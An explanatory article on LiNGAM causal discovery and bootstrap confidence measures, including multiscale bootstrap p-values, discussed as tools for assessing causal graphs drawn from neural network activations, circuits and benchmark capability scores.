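# Bootstrap confidence for LiNGAM causal graphs, and what it can certify about neural network internals

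## Causal graphs, network activations and two kinds of error

LiNGAM (linear non-Gaussian acyclic model) is a family of statistical methods that infer which variables cause which from observational data, meaning data from watching a system rather than experimenting on it. The methods produce a graph in which arrows run from causes to effects. An arrow can appear by chance in a finite dataset, so statisticians rerun the method on many resampled copies of the data and report how often each arrow reappears. Researchers now draw causal graphs of AI systems too, where the variables are numbers from inside a neural network or models' test scores. The usefulness of a confidence level for such an arrow depends on what the arrow means.

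### Arrows and interventions

Under the usual definition, given in *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* (Mooij, Peters and colleagues, 2014), X causes Y if forcing X to one value rather than another, while leaving the rest of the system alone, changes the distribution of Y. Within a chosen set of variables, X is a direct cause of Y if this distribution still changes when the experimenter holds every other variable in the set fixed. A causal graph has one node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Whether a cause is direct depends on the chosen set. If altitude affected temperature only through air pressure, an arrow from altitude to temperature would be correct in a graph of those two variables and wrong in a graph that also included pressure.

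A structural equation puts a formula behind the arrows into a variable. For a set of weather stations it might be

temperature = b × altitude + e,

where b is a negative number and e is the noise term: whatever else affects temperature, such as latitude or a nearby lake. The equation is a recipe and works in one direction only. Algebra allows anyone to solve it for altitude, but heating a weather station does not bring it down the mountain. In LiNGAM every variable has an equation of this kind, a weighted sum of its causes plus a noise term, and there are no feedback loops. The noise terms must be independent of one another and, as *AdaPS-LiNGAM* (2026) sets out the model, non-Gaussian, so their distributions may not follow the bell curve.

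Observing a value and imposing it can have different consequences. Mooij and colleagues use the example of a car's battery and its starter motor. Across all cars, dead batteries and broken starters are presumably unrelated. But a mechanic sees only cars that will not start, and among those, a car with a good battery very probably has a broken starter. The mechanic's records therefore show a strong association between broken starters and good batteries, even though breaking a car's starter would not charge its battery. The usual notation for imposing the value x on X is do(X = x), which distinguishes it from observing that X equals x.

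An association can also come from a hidden common cause, an unmeasured variable that influences two or more measured ones. Countries with more breeding storks have more human births, and the likely explanation is land area, since big countries have more of both. If an analyst leaves land area out, its effect becomes part of the noise terms for both storks and births. Those terms are then not independent, as LiNGAM assumes they are.

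### Why a correlation has no direction

The correlation of X with Y equals the correlation of Y with X, so it can't show which variable causes the other. For example, suppose X has variance 1 and Y = 0.6X + e, where the noise e has variance 0.64 and is independent of X. Then Y also has variance 1, and the correlation is 0.6. Regressing X on Y gives X = 0.6Y + e′, where e′ has variance 0.64 and is uncorrelated with Y, so the two equations fit equally well. If everything is Gaussian, "uncorrelated" implies "independent", so the backward equation meets every condition that the forward one meets, and no amount of data will distinguish them.

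Extra variables help somewhat, because some correlations vanish when the analyst holds a third variable fixed, and the pattern of vanishing correlations rules out some graphs. Usually several graphs remain, and together they form a *Markov equivalence class*. *An Introduction to Causal Discovery* (2024) explains that graphs in the same class imply the same dependences and independences, so they look identical to an observer. LiNGAM uses the shape of the noise to choose between them. According to *MARCEDES* (2026), every graph in the class can generate the same data when all the noise terms are Gaussian, but only one linear acyclic graph can when all of them are non-Gaussian.

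That statement applies to unlimited data from a system that obeys the model, and the methods are less reliable on real data. Mooij and colleagues collected 100 pairs of real variables, such as altitude and temperature, whose causal direction they could establish on other grounds. One of the best methods they tried, a relative of LiNGAM that allows curved relationships, got the direction right 63 percent of the time, give or take 10 points, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

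### Inside a language model

A language model first splits its input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a browser tool that lets non-experts experiment on such models. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron, which processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token. The whole computation from input to prediction is called a forward pass.

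*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each transformer layer as reading from a running sum, called the residual stream, and adding its output back in. At any depth, the stream is the original token vector plus everything the earlier layers have added. It may be a few hundred numbers wide in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one.

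An activation is the number that a unit or a direction in this space takes on a given input. A feature is a direction that represents a recognisable property of the input, such as being in French. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, point out that features typically spread across overlapping sets of units, so a single unit need not correspond to any one concept. It also follows from an observation by Elhage and colleagues that one could rotate the coordinates of the residual stream, and the weights that act on it, without changing the model's behaviour. Altitude and temperature are ready-made variables, but in a network somebody has to choose the variables, and a causal graph over a poor choice may be hard to interpret even if every arrow in it is correct.

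Otherwise the causal vocabulary carries over easily. Mechanistic Validity's *Structural Causal Models (Pearl Causal Hierarchy)* maps activations to variables, the layers' computations to structural equations, and the overwriting of an activation to an intervention. Activation patching is one such intervention. The researcher overwrites activations during one run with activations saved from a run on a different input, and checks how the output changes. Lincroft and colleagues take the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of", which the model completes with "Rome", and paste in one activation from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower. The model then answers "Paris". Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the technique has many subtleties, but it lets researchers intervene on a network in a way they cannot with storks.

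Geiger and colleagues emphasize this advantage. Researchers can measure and manipulate every small part of a network exactly, which they can't do with the weather or an economy. Geiger and colleagues also treat a network as a deterministic causal model, whose equations have no noise term, so it isn't obvious what LiNGAM's noise would be in a network.

### Sampling error and model error

An analyst usually can't draw a thousand new samples from the population to see how much an estimate varies. The bootstrap, which Efron (1979) introduced, uses the existing sample instead. From a dataset of n rows, the analyst draws n rows at random with replacement, so some rows appear more than once and others (about 37 percent in a large dataset) don't appear at all. Replacement is essential because without it, as *Efron's bootstrap* notes, the only sample of full size is the original one. The analyst repeats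 this perhaps a thousand times, computing the estimate on each new dataset, and the spread of the results approximates the variation across repeated real samples. *The bootstrap*, a set of course notes, describes this as "pretending that our sample is the whole population". To apply the bootstrap to a causal graph, the analyst reruns the entire inference on each resampled dataset. An arrow's bootstrap probability is the share of these runs in which it appears.

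A p-value, by contrast, is the probability, under a specified statistical model, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. This is the informal definition in the American Statistical Association's guidance, *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016). A fair coin gives 60 or more heads in 100 tosses about 3 percent of the time, so 60 heads has a p-value of roughly 0.03 in a test for a surplus of heads. This doesn't mean the coin has a 3 percent chance of being fair. A small p-value also doesn't show which part of the model is wrong. The calculation assumed that the coin was fair and the tosses were independent, and either assumption could be false.

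A precise estimate can be far from the truth. In spring 2021 Delphi-Facebook, an online survey, collected about 250,000 responses a week on whether American adults had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. By the end of May its estimate was 70 percent, according to Harvard (2021), when the official figure from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was 53 percent. The error was 17 percentage points, although the margin of error for a simple random sample of that size would be about 0.2.

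The 0.2 points measure sampling error, which comes from asking only some people and shrinks as the sample grows. The 17 points are almost entirely model error. The margin of error is valid only if respondents resemble a random draw of adults, and these respondents did not. More responses of the same kind would not have fixed this. The bootstrap would not have revealed it either, because if those 250,000 answers were resampled a thousand times, nearly every estimate would land within a fraction of a point of 70.

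Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues conclude in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* that more data can make a biased survey more misleading, because the confidence interval narrows around the wrong value. A survey of 25 people with the same bias would have had a margin of error of about 18 points, and its interval would have included the true figure about half the time. In causal inference, the false assumption might be that no hidden common cause exists. More data on storks and births would make the estimate of their correlation more precise, but the correlation would still not mean that storks cause births.

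### Three graphs of an AI system

People use "causal graph" to mean at least three things when discussing AI systems, and each depends on different assumptions that could fail.

A component graph shows which parts of a network change which others when someone intervenes on them. Its nodes are components such as attention heads and multilayer perceptrons. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) counts each component separately at every position in the text. Its graph for one simple task, working out which of two people in a sentence receives something, has about 590,000 edges in GPT-2 small and more than 25 million in Llama-3-8B. The architecture determines which connections are possible, so researchers look for the few that matter for some behaviour, a subgraph they call a circuit.

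In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) studied circuits in GPT-2 small for tasks such as completing a sentence with a later year than the one it mentions. The search methods they examined score each connection by how much patching it changes the output, or by a fast approximation of that change, then average the scores over many inputs and keep the connections that matter most. Méloux and colleagues repeated the search on 100 bootstrap datasets, and also with altered prompts and settings, and the circuits differed greatly under nearly every kind of variation. They add that researchers seldom report any measure of uncertainty with their circuits. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review, lists inferring such graphs from activations and interventions among the problems statisticians could help with.

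A concept graph describes things in the world or in a text, and is inferred from a network's activations. Chen, Liu and Wang (2025), in *Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement*, had GPT-4 and DeepSeek write stories with a background, a condition and an ending, fed the stories to several other language models, and recovered a graph of the three parts from each model's last layer. They compared each graph with the common-sense one, in which the background leads to the condition and both lead to the ending. Those arrows describe how the parts of a story are related, so they could all be correct even if no part of the network computes the ending from the background.

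*LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs (2026)* also uses concepts as nodes, but it makes a stronger claim by presenting the graph as a picture of the model's own reasoning. The model under study picks out the concepts and rewrites the examples itself. Supporting the paper's claim requires evidence about the network itself.

In a capability graph, the variables are abilities, and each row of data is a whole model rather than an input. Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, analysed the scores of more than 1,500 models on six benchmarks. They inferred a chain from general problem-solving through instruction-following to mathematical reasoning. Many of the models are modified versions of the same few base models, and a strong base could raise every score at once,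 so Jin and colleagues had to control for the base model as a common cause. Testing an arrow in this graph directly would require training models to be better at one ability and checking whether the next one improved, rather than patching a single network.

The number of existing models limits the data for capability graphs. Data for the other two are easy to collect, because a researcher can run a network on another hundred thousand inputs. The extra data shrink the error bars, which measure sampling error, but don't change whether the assumptions behind the arrows are true. When does a small error bar justify a causal claim about a network?

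## How LiNGAM finds the direction of cause from non-Gaussian noise

A small error bar can support an arrow only if the method would get the arrow right given unlimited data. *A Linear Non-Gaussian Acyclic Model for Causal Discovery* (Shimizu, Hoyer and colleagues, 2006) proved that LiNGAM would do so under a short list of assumptions. Everything else about the method, including its error bars, depends on those assumptions.

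### The model and its assumptions

For m variables, the model is

x = Bx + e.

Here x is the list of observed variables, each with its mean subtracted, e is the list of their noise terms, and B is an m-by-m matrix of coefficients. The entry b_ij is the direct effect of x_j on x_i, and it is zero if there is no arrow from x_j to x_i. One of the examples in Shimizu and colleagues' paper has four variables:

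x4 = e4
x2 = 0.2 x4 + e2
x1 = x4 + e1
x3 = −2 x2 − 5 x1 + e3

B then has four non-zero entries (0.2, 1, −2 and −5), one for each arrow. One causal order is x4, x2, x1, x3. Swapping x1 and x2 gives another valid order, because neither influences the other.

The model makes these assumptions:

- Each variable is a linear function of its causes. If temperature fell quickly over the first kilometre of altitude and slowly after that, the model would be wrong.
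- There are no feedback loops, so the variables have a causal order. If B lists the variables in that order, all its entries on and above the diagonal are zero.
- The noise terms are independent of one another. This is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated, because the value of one noise term must carry no information at all about another, not even about its likely size.
- Every noise term has non-zero variance. If temperature were an exact linear function of altitude, regressing either variable on the other would leave residuals of zero, and there would be nothing to compare.
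- At most one noise term is Gaussian. Shimizu and colleagues required all of them to be non-Gaussian, but the weaker condition is enough.
- No hidden common cause influences two or more of the variables. This follows from independence, as the storks and births showed. Some variants of LiNGAM drop the requirement, including the one in *Generalization of LiNGAM that allows confounding* (2024).

The coefficients and noise distributions must also be the same for every row of data, and the rows must be independent draws.

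LiNGAM does not need to assume *faithfulness*, which means that effects along different paths never cancel exactly. Methods that look for vanishing correlations usually do. Suppose x2 = x1 + e2 and x3 = x2 − x1 + e3. The direct effect of x1 on x3 cancels its effect through x2, so x1 and x3 are uncorrelated. A correlation-based method would probably leave out the arrow between them, but LiNGAM can still recover it.

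### The two-variable case

Suppose x1 causes x2, with

x1 = e1
x2 = x1 + e2,

where e1 and e2 are independent and each has mean 0 and variance 1. An analyst who sees only the data can run a regression in each direction.

Regressing x2 on x1 gives a coefficient of 1 and leaves the residual e2. By assumption e2 is independent of x1.

Regressing x1 on x2 gives a coefficient of 1/2, which is the covariance of the two variables (1) divided by the variance of x2 (2). The residual is

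r = x1 − x2/2 = e1 − (e1 + e2)/2 = (e1 − e2)/2.

This residual is uncorrelated with x2 because their covariance is half the average of (e1 − e2)(e1 + e2) = e1² − e2², and e1² and e2² both average 1. Least-squares regression always leaves residuals uncorrelated with the predictor, in either direction. Ni (2026) therefore concludes in the review *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* that a test of correlation cannot implement LiNGAM.

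But r and x2 contain the same two noise terms, which usually makes them dependent. If the noise is uniform, e1 and e2 each lie between about −1.73 and 1.73. Their sum, x2, can be close to its maximum only if both terms are close to theirs, and then their difference is close to zero. When x2 is near zero, the difference can take almost any value in its range. So the residual's spread shrinks as x2 moves away from zero. With Laplace noise, the spread grows instead. Its heavy tails occasionally produce very large values, and a very large x2 usually comes from one large noise term rather than two, so the residual tends to be large as well.

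The covariance of r² and x2² measures this pattern. The average of their product is

E[r² x2²] = E[(e1² − e2²)²]/4 = (E[e1⁴] + E[e2⁴] − 2)/4.

For a variable with mean 0 and variance 1, the excess kurtosis k is E[e⁴] − 3, so this equals (k1 + k2 + 4)/4. The averages of r² and x2² are 1/2 and 2, and their product is 1. Subtracting it gives

Cov(r², x2²) = (k1 + k2)/4.

| Noise in x1 | Noise in x2 | Excess kurtoses | Covariance of squares, wrong direction | Covariance of squares, true direction |
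|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | Laplace | 3, 3 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Uniform | Uniform | −1.2, −1.2 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Laplace | Gaussian | 3, 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Gaussian | Gaussian | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

The true direction gives 0 in every row because x1 and e2 are independent, and so are their squares. When both noise terms are Gaussian, the wrong direction also gives 0, so the analyst can't tell which direction is true.

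This covariance can be zero even when the variables are dependent. If k1 were 1.2 and k2 were −1.2, it would be zero in the wrong direction, although neither noise term is Gaussian. The covariance of r³ with x2 is (k1 − k2)/8, so it would be 0.3 in this case and reveal the dependence. If the noise is skewed, the covariance of r² with x2 can also reveal it. Practical versions of LiNGAM tend to use broader measures, such as mutual information, which is zero only when two variables are independent.

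The strength of the effect matters too. For other coefficients and variances, rescale r and x2 so that each has variance 1. The covariance of their squares is then

ρ²(1 − ρ²)(k1 + k2),

where ρ is the correlation between x1 and x2. It is largest when x1 accounts for half the variance of x2, as in the example. It approaches zero when x1 hardly affects x2, and also when x1 determines x2 almost completely.

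### The Darmois-Skitovitch theorem

The Darmois-Skitovitch theorem establishes that the wrong direction always leaves some dependence, which checking one covariance after another could never do. According to the theorem, if two weighted sums of the same independent random variables are independent of each other, then every variable with a non-zero weight in both sums is Gaussian.

In the example, the two sums are x2 = e1 + e2 and r = e1/2 − e2/2. Both noise terms have non-zero weights in both sums, so r and x2 can be independent only if e1 and e2 are both Gaussian. Ni does the same calculation for any non-zero coefficient and any variances, and both noise terms again appear in both sums. The theorem therefore covers every non-Gaussian shape, including shapes for which the covariance of squares is zero.

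Conversely, r and x2 are independent if both noise terms are Gaussian. *Causal Discovery with Continuous Additive Noise Models* (2013) states that a linear two-variable model with independent noise can be reversed if and only if the cause and the noise are both Gaussian.

One non-Gaussian term out of the two is therefore enough to identify the direction, as in the table's third row. *GaussDetect-LiNGAM* (2025) proposes testing the forward noise for Gaussianity instead of testing for independence in the reverse regression, on the grounds that the two tests are equivalent. By the theorem, this can hold only when the cause is Gaussian too. If the cause were Laplace and the noise Gaussian, the noise would pass a Gaussianity test, but the residual of the reverse regression would still depend on the regressor.

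With more variables, LiNGAM can recover the whole graph only if at most one noise term is Gaussian. If several are, part of the graph is often still recoverable. *Causal discovery of linear acyclic models with arbitrary distributions* (2012) defines classes of graphs that no amount of data can tell apart in this mixed case, and *Learning linear acyclic causal model including Gaussian noise using ancestral relationships* (2024) gives an algorithm that finds the right class. A sum that includes an independent non-Gaussian term can't be Gaussian, so barring exact cancellation, a Gaussian variable has no non-Gaussian causes. Therefore, if one of two directly connected variables is Gaussian and the other isn't, the arrow must start at the Gaussian one.

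The theorem gives no indication of how strong the dependence will be or how much data an analyst would need to detect it.

### ICA-LiNGAM

Shimizu and colleagues' original algorithm, ICA-LiNGAM, finds all the arrows together. Solving x = Bx + e for the noise gives e = Wx, where W = I − B and I is the identity matrix, so knowing W is enough to find B. The observed variables are mixtures of independent noise terms, which independent component analysis (ICA) can separate when at most one noise term is Gaussian. A common version, FastICA, looks for the weighted sums of the data that are least Gaussian, because a mixture of independent variables tends to be closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves.

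ICA recovers the rows of W, but in an arbitrary order and at an arbitrary scale. The rest of the algorithm corrects both. In the two-variable example, the true W has rows (1, 0) and (−1, 1). Suppose ICA returns (−2, 2) and (3, 0).

1. Permute. As the rows stand, the diagonal entries are −2 and 0. In the correct arrangement every diagonal entry is non-zero, since each variable contains its own noise. Swapping the rows gives (3, 0) and (−2, 2), with 3 and 2 on the diagonal. Shimizu and colleagues prove that when there are no feedback loops, exactly one arrangement has no zeros there.
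2. Rescale. Dividing each row by its diagonal entry gives (1, 0) and (−1, 1), which is the true W.
3. Subtract. I − W is B, and its only non-zero entry is the effect of x1 on x2, which equals 1.
4. Order and prune. The algorithm looks for an order of the variables in which every arrow points forward, then removes arrows too weak to distinguish from zero.

With real data, no estimated entry is exactly zero, so the first and last steps are approximate. The algorithm picks the row arrangement that best avoids small numbers on the diagonal. It then looks for an order of the variables that makes the backward coefficients as small as possible, and sets those coefficients to zero.

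Shimizu and colleagues tested the complete procedure, including pruning, on 1,000 random simulated datasets for each setting. With five variables and 1,000 rows, it kept 90.5 percent of the true arrows and wrongly included 12.3 percent of the absent ones. With 10,000 rows, it kept 97.1 percent and wrongly included 7.4 percent. It did worse with ten variables and 1,000 rows, keeping 80.6 percent of the true arrows and wrongly including 22.0 percent of the absent ones.

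Those datasets were consistent with the model's assumptions, but Shimizu and colleagues also tested the algorithm on 22 real time series, including share prices, river flows and temperatures. The causal order in a time series is known because later values cannot cause earlier ones. They cut each series into windows of three, five or seven consecutive values, treated each position in the window as a variable, and ran the algorithm 100 times from different starting points. It recovered the correct time order in 5 series and the exact reverse in 9. It found no effects in one series and gave no consistent answer for the other 7.

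The nine reversed orders were consistent from run to run, so stability did not indicate correctness. Some failures were predictable. Values just before a window can influence several values inside it, which makes them hidden common causes. The daily price of IBM shares, one of the reversed series, behaves much like a random walk, in which each value is the previous one plus a small change. Successive prices are almost perfectly correlated, so the formula ρ²(1 − ρ²)(k1 + k2) gives almost no signal.

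### DirectLiNGAM

*DirectLiNGAM* (2011) replaces ICA with a series of regressions like those in the two-variable case. It looks first for an exogenous variable, one that no other variable in the set influences. Under the model's assumptions, a variable is exogenous if and only if it is independent of every residual left by regressing the other variables on it. The algorithm proceeds as follows:

1. For each candidate variable, regress every other variable on it and measure how strongly the residuals depend on the candidate.
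2. Put the candidate with the least total dependence first in the causal order.
3. Replace each remaining variable with its residual from the regression on the chosen one, which removes the chosen variable's influence.
4. Repeat with the residuals until every variable has a place.

Finally, the analyst regresses each variable on those earlier in the order to estimate the coefficients, and prunes the weak ones.

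The chain x1 = e1, x2 = x1 + e2, x3 = x2 + e3 shows why the third step works. Regressing x2 and x3 on x1 leaves the residuals e2 and e2 + e3, both independent of x1. Regressing x1 on x2 or on x3 leaves a residual that shares noise terms with the predictor, so x1 comes first. The residuals e2 and e2 + e3 then form the two-variable problem again, with e2 as the cause. The residuals always form a smaller LiNGAM model that keeps the order of the remaining variables.

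ICA-LiNGAM and DirectLiNGAM rely on the same assumptions but have different guarantees. ICA gradually improves its weights from a random starting point, so it may stop at a local optimum, and a different start may give a different W. Shimizu and colleagues acknowledged this and noted that ICA tends to be stable when the model holds and unstable when it doesn't. ICA-LiNGAM's ordering steps also compare the sizes of coefficients, which depend on units, so measuring altitude in kilometres instead of metres could change the estimated order. DirectLiNGAM needs no starting point and finishes in as many steps as there are variables. It is guaranteed to find the right order if the data follow the model exactly and the sample is infinite.

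With a finite sample, that certainty disappears. DirectLiNGAM never revises its earlier choices, so if it puts the wrong variable first, all later steps use residuals from the wrong regressions. It also needs at least as many rows as variables. *AdaPS-LiNGAM* proves that with fewer rows, the residuals all become zero while at least two variables are still unordered. Subtracting the mean from n values leaves n − 1 dimensions of variation, and each round of regression removes one more. With 50 rows and 100 variables, no variation is left after 49 rounds, and the last 51 variables remain unordered. *AdaPS-LiNGAM* avoids this by computing each residual from the original data, using only a few of the earlier variables. For a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide, the standard algorithm would need at least 4,096 inputs, which are easy to collect, but detecting the dependence may take far more.

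### When the noise is close to Gaussian

Noise that is only slightly non-Gaussian still satisfies LiNGAM's assumptions, so LiNGAM would find the right direction with unlimited data. But the dependence it relies on is weak, and Ni warns that such noise can provide little directional information in a finite sample.

The two-variable example gives a rough idea of how much data is needed. If both noise terms have excess kurtosis k, the covariance of squares in the wrong direction is k/2. When the noise is nearly Gaussian, an estimate of that covariance from n rows has a standard deviation of about 2/√n. For the covariance to be at least twice this standard deviation, n must be at least 64/k². An excess kurtosis of 0.1 therefore requires about 6,400 rows, and 0.01 requires about 640,000. Other measures of dependence would give different constants, and skewed noise would help, but a faint signal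 that is ten times weaker generally requires about a hundred times as many rows.

Sokol, Maathuis and Falkeborg (2014), in *Quantifying identifiability in independent component analysis*, reached the same scaling more generally. They considered noise that comes from a Gaussian with probability 1 − β and from another distribution with probability β, and let β shrink as the sample size n grew. If β shrinks in proportion to 1/√n or faster, the data end up as close to the wrong model's distribution as to the right one's, measured by the largest gap between cumulative probabilities. The sample size must therefore grow faster than 1/β² for the direction to become clear.

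Sokol and colleagues checked this in simulations with two variables whose correlation was 0.4, mixing a share β of exponential noise into Gaussian noise. As the sample size n grew, the data moved clearly away from the wrong model when β shrank as n^(−1/4) (about 12 percent at 5,000 rows), but not when it shrank as 1/√n (about 1.4 percent). They left open how their limiting results translate into exact sample sizes or the accuracy of particular algorithms.

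LiNGAM chooses a direction even when the dependence is weak. *Statistical Inference for Bivariate Functional Causal Discovery* (Prakash, Xia and Erosheva, 2026) points out that the 2006 and 2011 LiNGAM papers choose the direction by comparing measures of dependence, but don't define a measure of uncertainty for that choice. *Computing p-values of LiNGAM outputs via Multiscale Bootstrap* (Komatsu, Shimizu and Shimodaira, 2009) proposed such a measure, based on resampling the data.

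## Ordinary and multiscale bootstrap p-values for LiNGAM

Biologists had already faced this problem with evolutionary trees. Like LiNGAM, a tree-building algorithm returns a single structure, and a slightly different sample might have led to another. In 1985, Felsenstein proposed reporting a tree's bootstrap probability, the share of resampled datasets in which that tree comes out best. He also used this share as a p-value, rejecting trees with very small shares, but it is biased when used this way. Komatsu and colleagues adapted a correction for this bias, the multiscale bootstrap, to LiNGAM.

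### Bootstrap probabilities for trees and graphs

"Confidence" in an arrow can mean the chance that the arrow is true or how strongly a particular algorithm supports it, given the data. Friedman, Goldszmidt and Wyner (1999) draw this distinction in *Data Analysis with Bayesian Networks*. Resampling estimates the algorithm's support, measured as the probability that it would return the arrow from a fresh dataset of the same size. If the algorithm finds the right graph given unlimited data, this probability approaches 1 for true arrows and 0 for false ones as the dataset grows. Otherwise, it may approach 1 for a false arrow.

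Friedman and colleagues tested how well bootstrap probabilities identify the true features of a network. They generated datasets of 100 to 1,000 rows from three known Bayesian networks (graphs of direct dependences between variables) with 37, 76 and 100 variables. For each dataset, they ran their algorithm on 100 resamples and accepted every feature whose bootstrap probability exceeded a threshold. Most of the mistakes were missed features. Features with high bootstrap probabilities were rarely false, even when the dataset was small for the size of the network. But the data came from networks of the kind the algorithm searches for, so the test did not cover cases where the algorithm's assumptions are false.

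A low bootstrap probability can mislead too. *Assessing the Uncertainty of the Cluster Analysis Using the Bootstrap Resampling* (Shimodaira, 2002), a review in Japanese, gives an example with 105 candidate evolutionary trees for six mammals, compared using 3,414 amino acids from each. The tree that later data supported had a bootstrap probability below 0.05, so a biologist using a 5 percent threshold would have rejected it. Its corrected p-value was above 0.05. Any test will sometimes reject a true hypothesis, but Shimodaira argues that the bias of the bootstrap probability makes this happen more often than it should.

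### Why the bootstrap probability is biased

An unbiased test at the 5 percent level rejects a hypothesis in 5 percent of datasets when the truth lies exactly on the boundary of the hypothesis. It rejects at most that often when the hypothesis is true and at least that often when it is false. The corresponding statements hold at every other level, so on the boundary the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

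The theory of the bias represents the whole dataset as a point y, which equals an unknown true point μ plus standard Gaussian noise. The analyst doesn't need to know how to convert the data into y, only that some conversion exists for which this model holds at least approximately. The Gaussian noise describes how an estimate varies from sample to sample, so it doesn't conflict with LiNGAM's requirement that the noise terms in the data be non-Gaussian. A hypothesis such as "x1 causes x2" corresponds to a region H of this space, and it is true if μ lies inside H.

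Suppose y lies outside H, at a distance d from the nearest point on the boundary. The bootstrap probability is the share of new points scattered around y that land in H. To calculate the p-value, we assume the truth is at the boundary point nearest to y, scatter new points around it, and find the share that land outside H at a distance of at least d.

If the boundary is flat, the two shares are equal by symmetry. Both are 1 − Φ(d), where Φ(d) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below d. But if H bulges towards y, its boundary curves away on either side of the nearest point. Fewer of the points scattered around y then reach H, so the bootstrap probability falls. Meanwhile H takes up less than half of the space around the boundary point, so more of the points scattered there land far outside it, and the p-value rises. Shimodaira gives the two quantities as

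bootstrap probability = 1 − Φ(d + c)

p-value = 1 − Φ(d − c),

where c measures the effect of the curvature. For a bulging region c is positive, so the bootstrap probability is too small and a test based on it rejects the hypothesis too often. If the boundary curves the other way, c is negative and the bootstrap probability is too large.

More data reduce the bias because they shrink the noise relative to the region, and a smooth boundary is closer to flat at smaller scales. With n rows, the ordinary bootstrap's rejection rate on the boundary differs from the intended rate by an amount of order n^(−1/2), and the multiscale bootstrap's by an amount of order n^(−3/2). Quadrupling the data therefore roughly halves the ordinary bootstrap's error and divides the multiscale error by about eight. These rates don't give the size of either error for a particular dataset, because each error also depends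 on an unknown constant.

The rates hold only for smooth boundaries, because a corner doesn't look flat even from close up. Komatsu and colleagues acknowledge that no unbiased test exists when the boundary isn't smooth, but cite theory showing that the multiscale p-value is still less biased than the bootstrap probability. Shimodaira is more cautious because the correction in effect replaces the corner with a smooth curve, which may be inaccurate if the corner is too sharp to ignore.

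### Resampling at several scales

The values d and c are hard to calculate for a complicated algorithm. Shimodaira's method estimates them by varying the number of rows in each resample. A resample with n* rows instead of n has scale σ, where σ² = n/n*. Smaller resamples have a larger scale and scatter more widely around y. H is closer relative to this wider scatter, but its boundary is more sharply curved. The bootstrap probability becomes 1 − Φ(d/σ + cσ), so d and c contribute in different proportions at different scales.

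The procedure is as follows:

1. Choose several resample sizes, some below n and some above it. At each size, draw many resamples with replacement, rerun the algorithm on each and compute the bootstrap probability of the hypothesis.
2. Convert each bootstrap probability into a z-value, the number that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds with that probability. A probability of 0.5 gives z = 0, and 0.025 gives z = 1.96.
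3. Multiply each z by σ. According to the formula above, σz = d + cσ², which is a straight line when plotted against σ².
4. Fit a line or a more flexible curve to these points.
5. Extend it to σ² = −1, where the line has the value d − c. The corrected p-value is 1 − Φ(d − c).

A scale of −1 is only a way to reverse the sign of c, since actual resampling at that scale would require −n rows. At the usual resample size, σ² is 1 and the line's value is d + c, which gives the ordinary bootstrap probability.

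For example, suppose the dataset has 1,000 rows, d is 1.4 and c is 0.3.

| Rows per resample | σ² | σz | z | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.5 | 1.55 | 2.19 | 0.014 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.70 | 1.70 | 0.045 |
| 500 | 2 | 2.00 | 1.41 | 0.079 |
| 250 | 4 | 2.60 | 1.30 | 0.097 |
| extrapolated | −1 | 1.10 | – | 0.136 |

The analyst recovers the line from only the first four probabilities. The ordinary bootstrap probability is 0.045, so a test at the 5 percent level rejects the hypothesis. The corrected p-value is 0.136, so the test no longer rejects it. The correction lowers the confidence that the hypothesis is false from 95.5 percent to 86.4 percent.

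The correction is sensitive to the slope of the line, because the extrapolation subtracts twice the slope from the value at σ² = 1. With the same value at σ² = 1, an estimated slope of 0.2 would give a corrected p-value of 0.097, and a slope of 0.4 would give 0.184. The analyst therefore needs many resamples at each scale to reduce the noise in the estimated slope.

Komatsu and colleagues fit curves to the points rather than assuming a straight line. They use polynomials, which suit smooth boundaries, and another family of curves meant for cone-shaped regions, then choose among them with a criterion that penalises extra parameters. They approximate the chosen curve near σ² = 1 by the first h terms of its Taylor series and extrapolate from this approximation. With h = 1 the result is the ordinary bootstrap probability, and with h = 2 it is a straight-line extrapolation like the one in the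 table. A larger h removes more of the bias in large samples but makes the estimate less stable, so analysts usually set h to 2 or 3.

### MB-LiNGAM

Komatsu and colleagues named the combined procedure MB-LiNGAM and also published it in conference proceedings, as *Assessing Statistical Reliability of LiNGAM via Multiscale Bootstrap* (2010). For each pair of variables it tests four hypotheses:

- x1 directly causes x2, and the effect is positive.
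- x1 directly causes x2, and the effect is negative.
- x2 directly causes x1, and the effect is positive.
- x2 directly causes x1, and the effect is negative.

The analyst runs LiNGAM on every resample at every scale, counts how often the output agrees with each hypothesis, and applies the correction to each hypothesis separately. Komatsu and colleagues used ICA-LiNGAM in their simulations. To lower the risk of a local optimum, they ran ICA from several random starting points on each resample and kept the best solution.

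Splitting the hypotheses by sign makes their boundaries smoother. With two variables, ICA-LiNGAM estimates an effect in each direction, b21 for x1 on x2 and b12 for x2 on x1, then keeps whichever is larger in absolute value. On a plane with b12 and b21 as its axes, the four hypotheses are four equal wedges that meet at the origin. Each wedge still has a right-angled corner there, where neither variable affects the other, but its boundary is smoother than that of the unsigned hypothesis "x1 causes x2", which would consist of two opposite wedges joined only at the origin.

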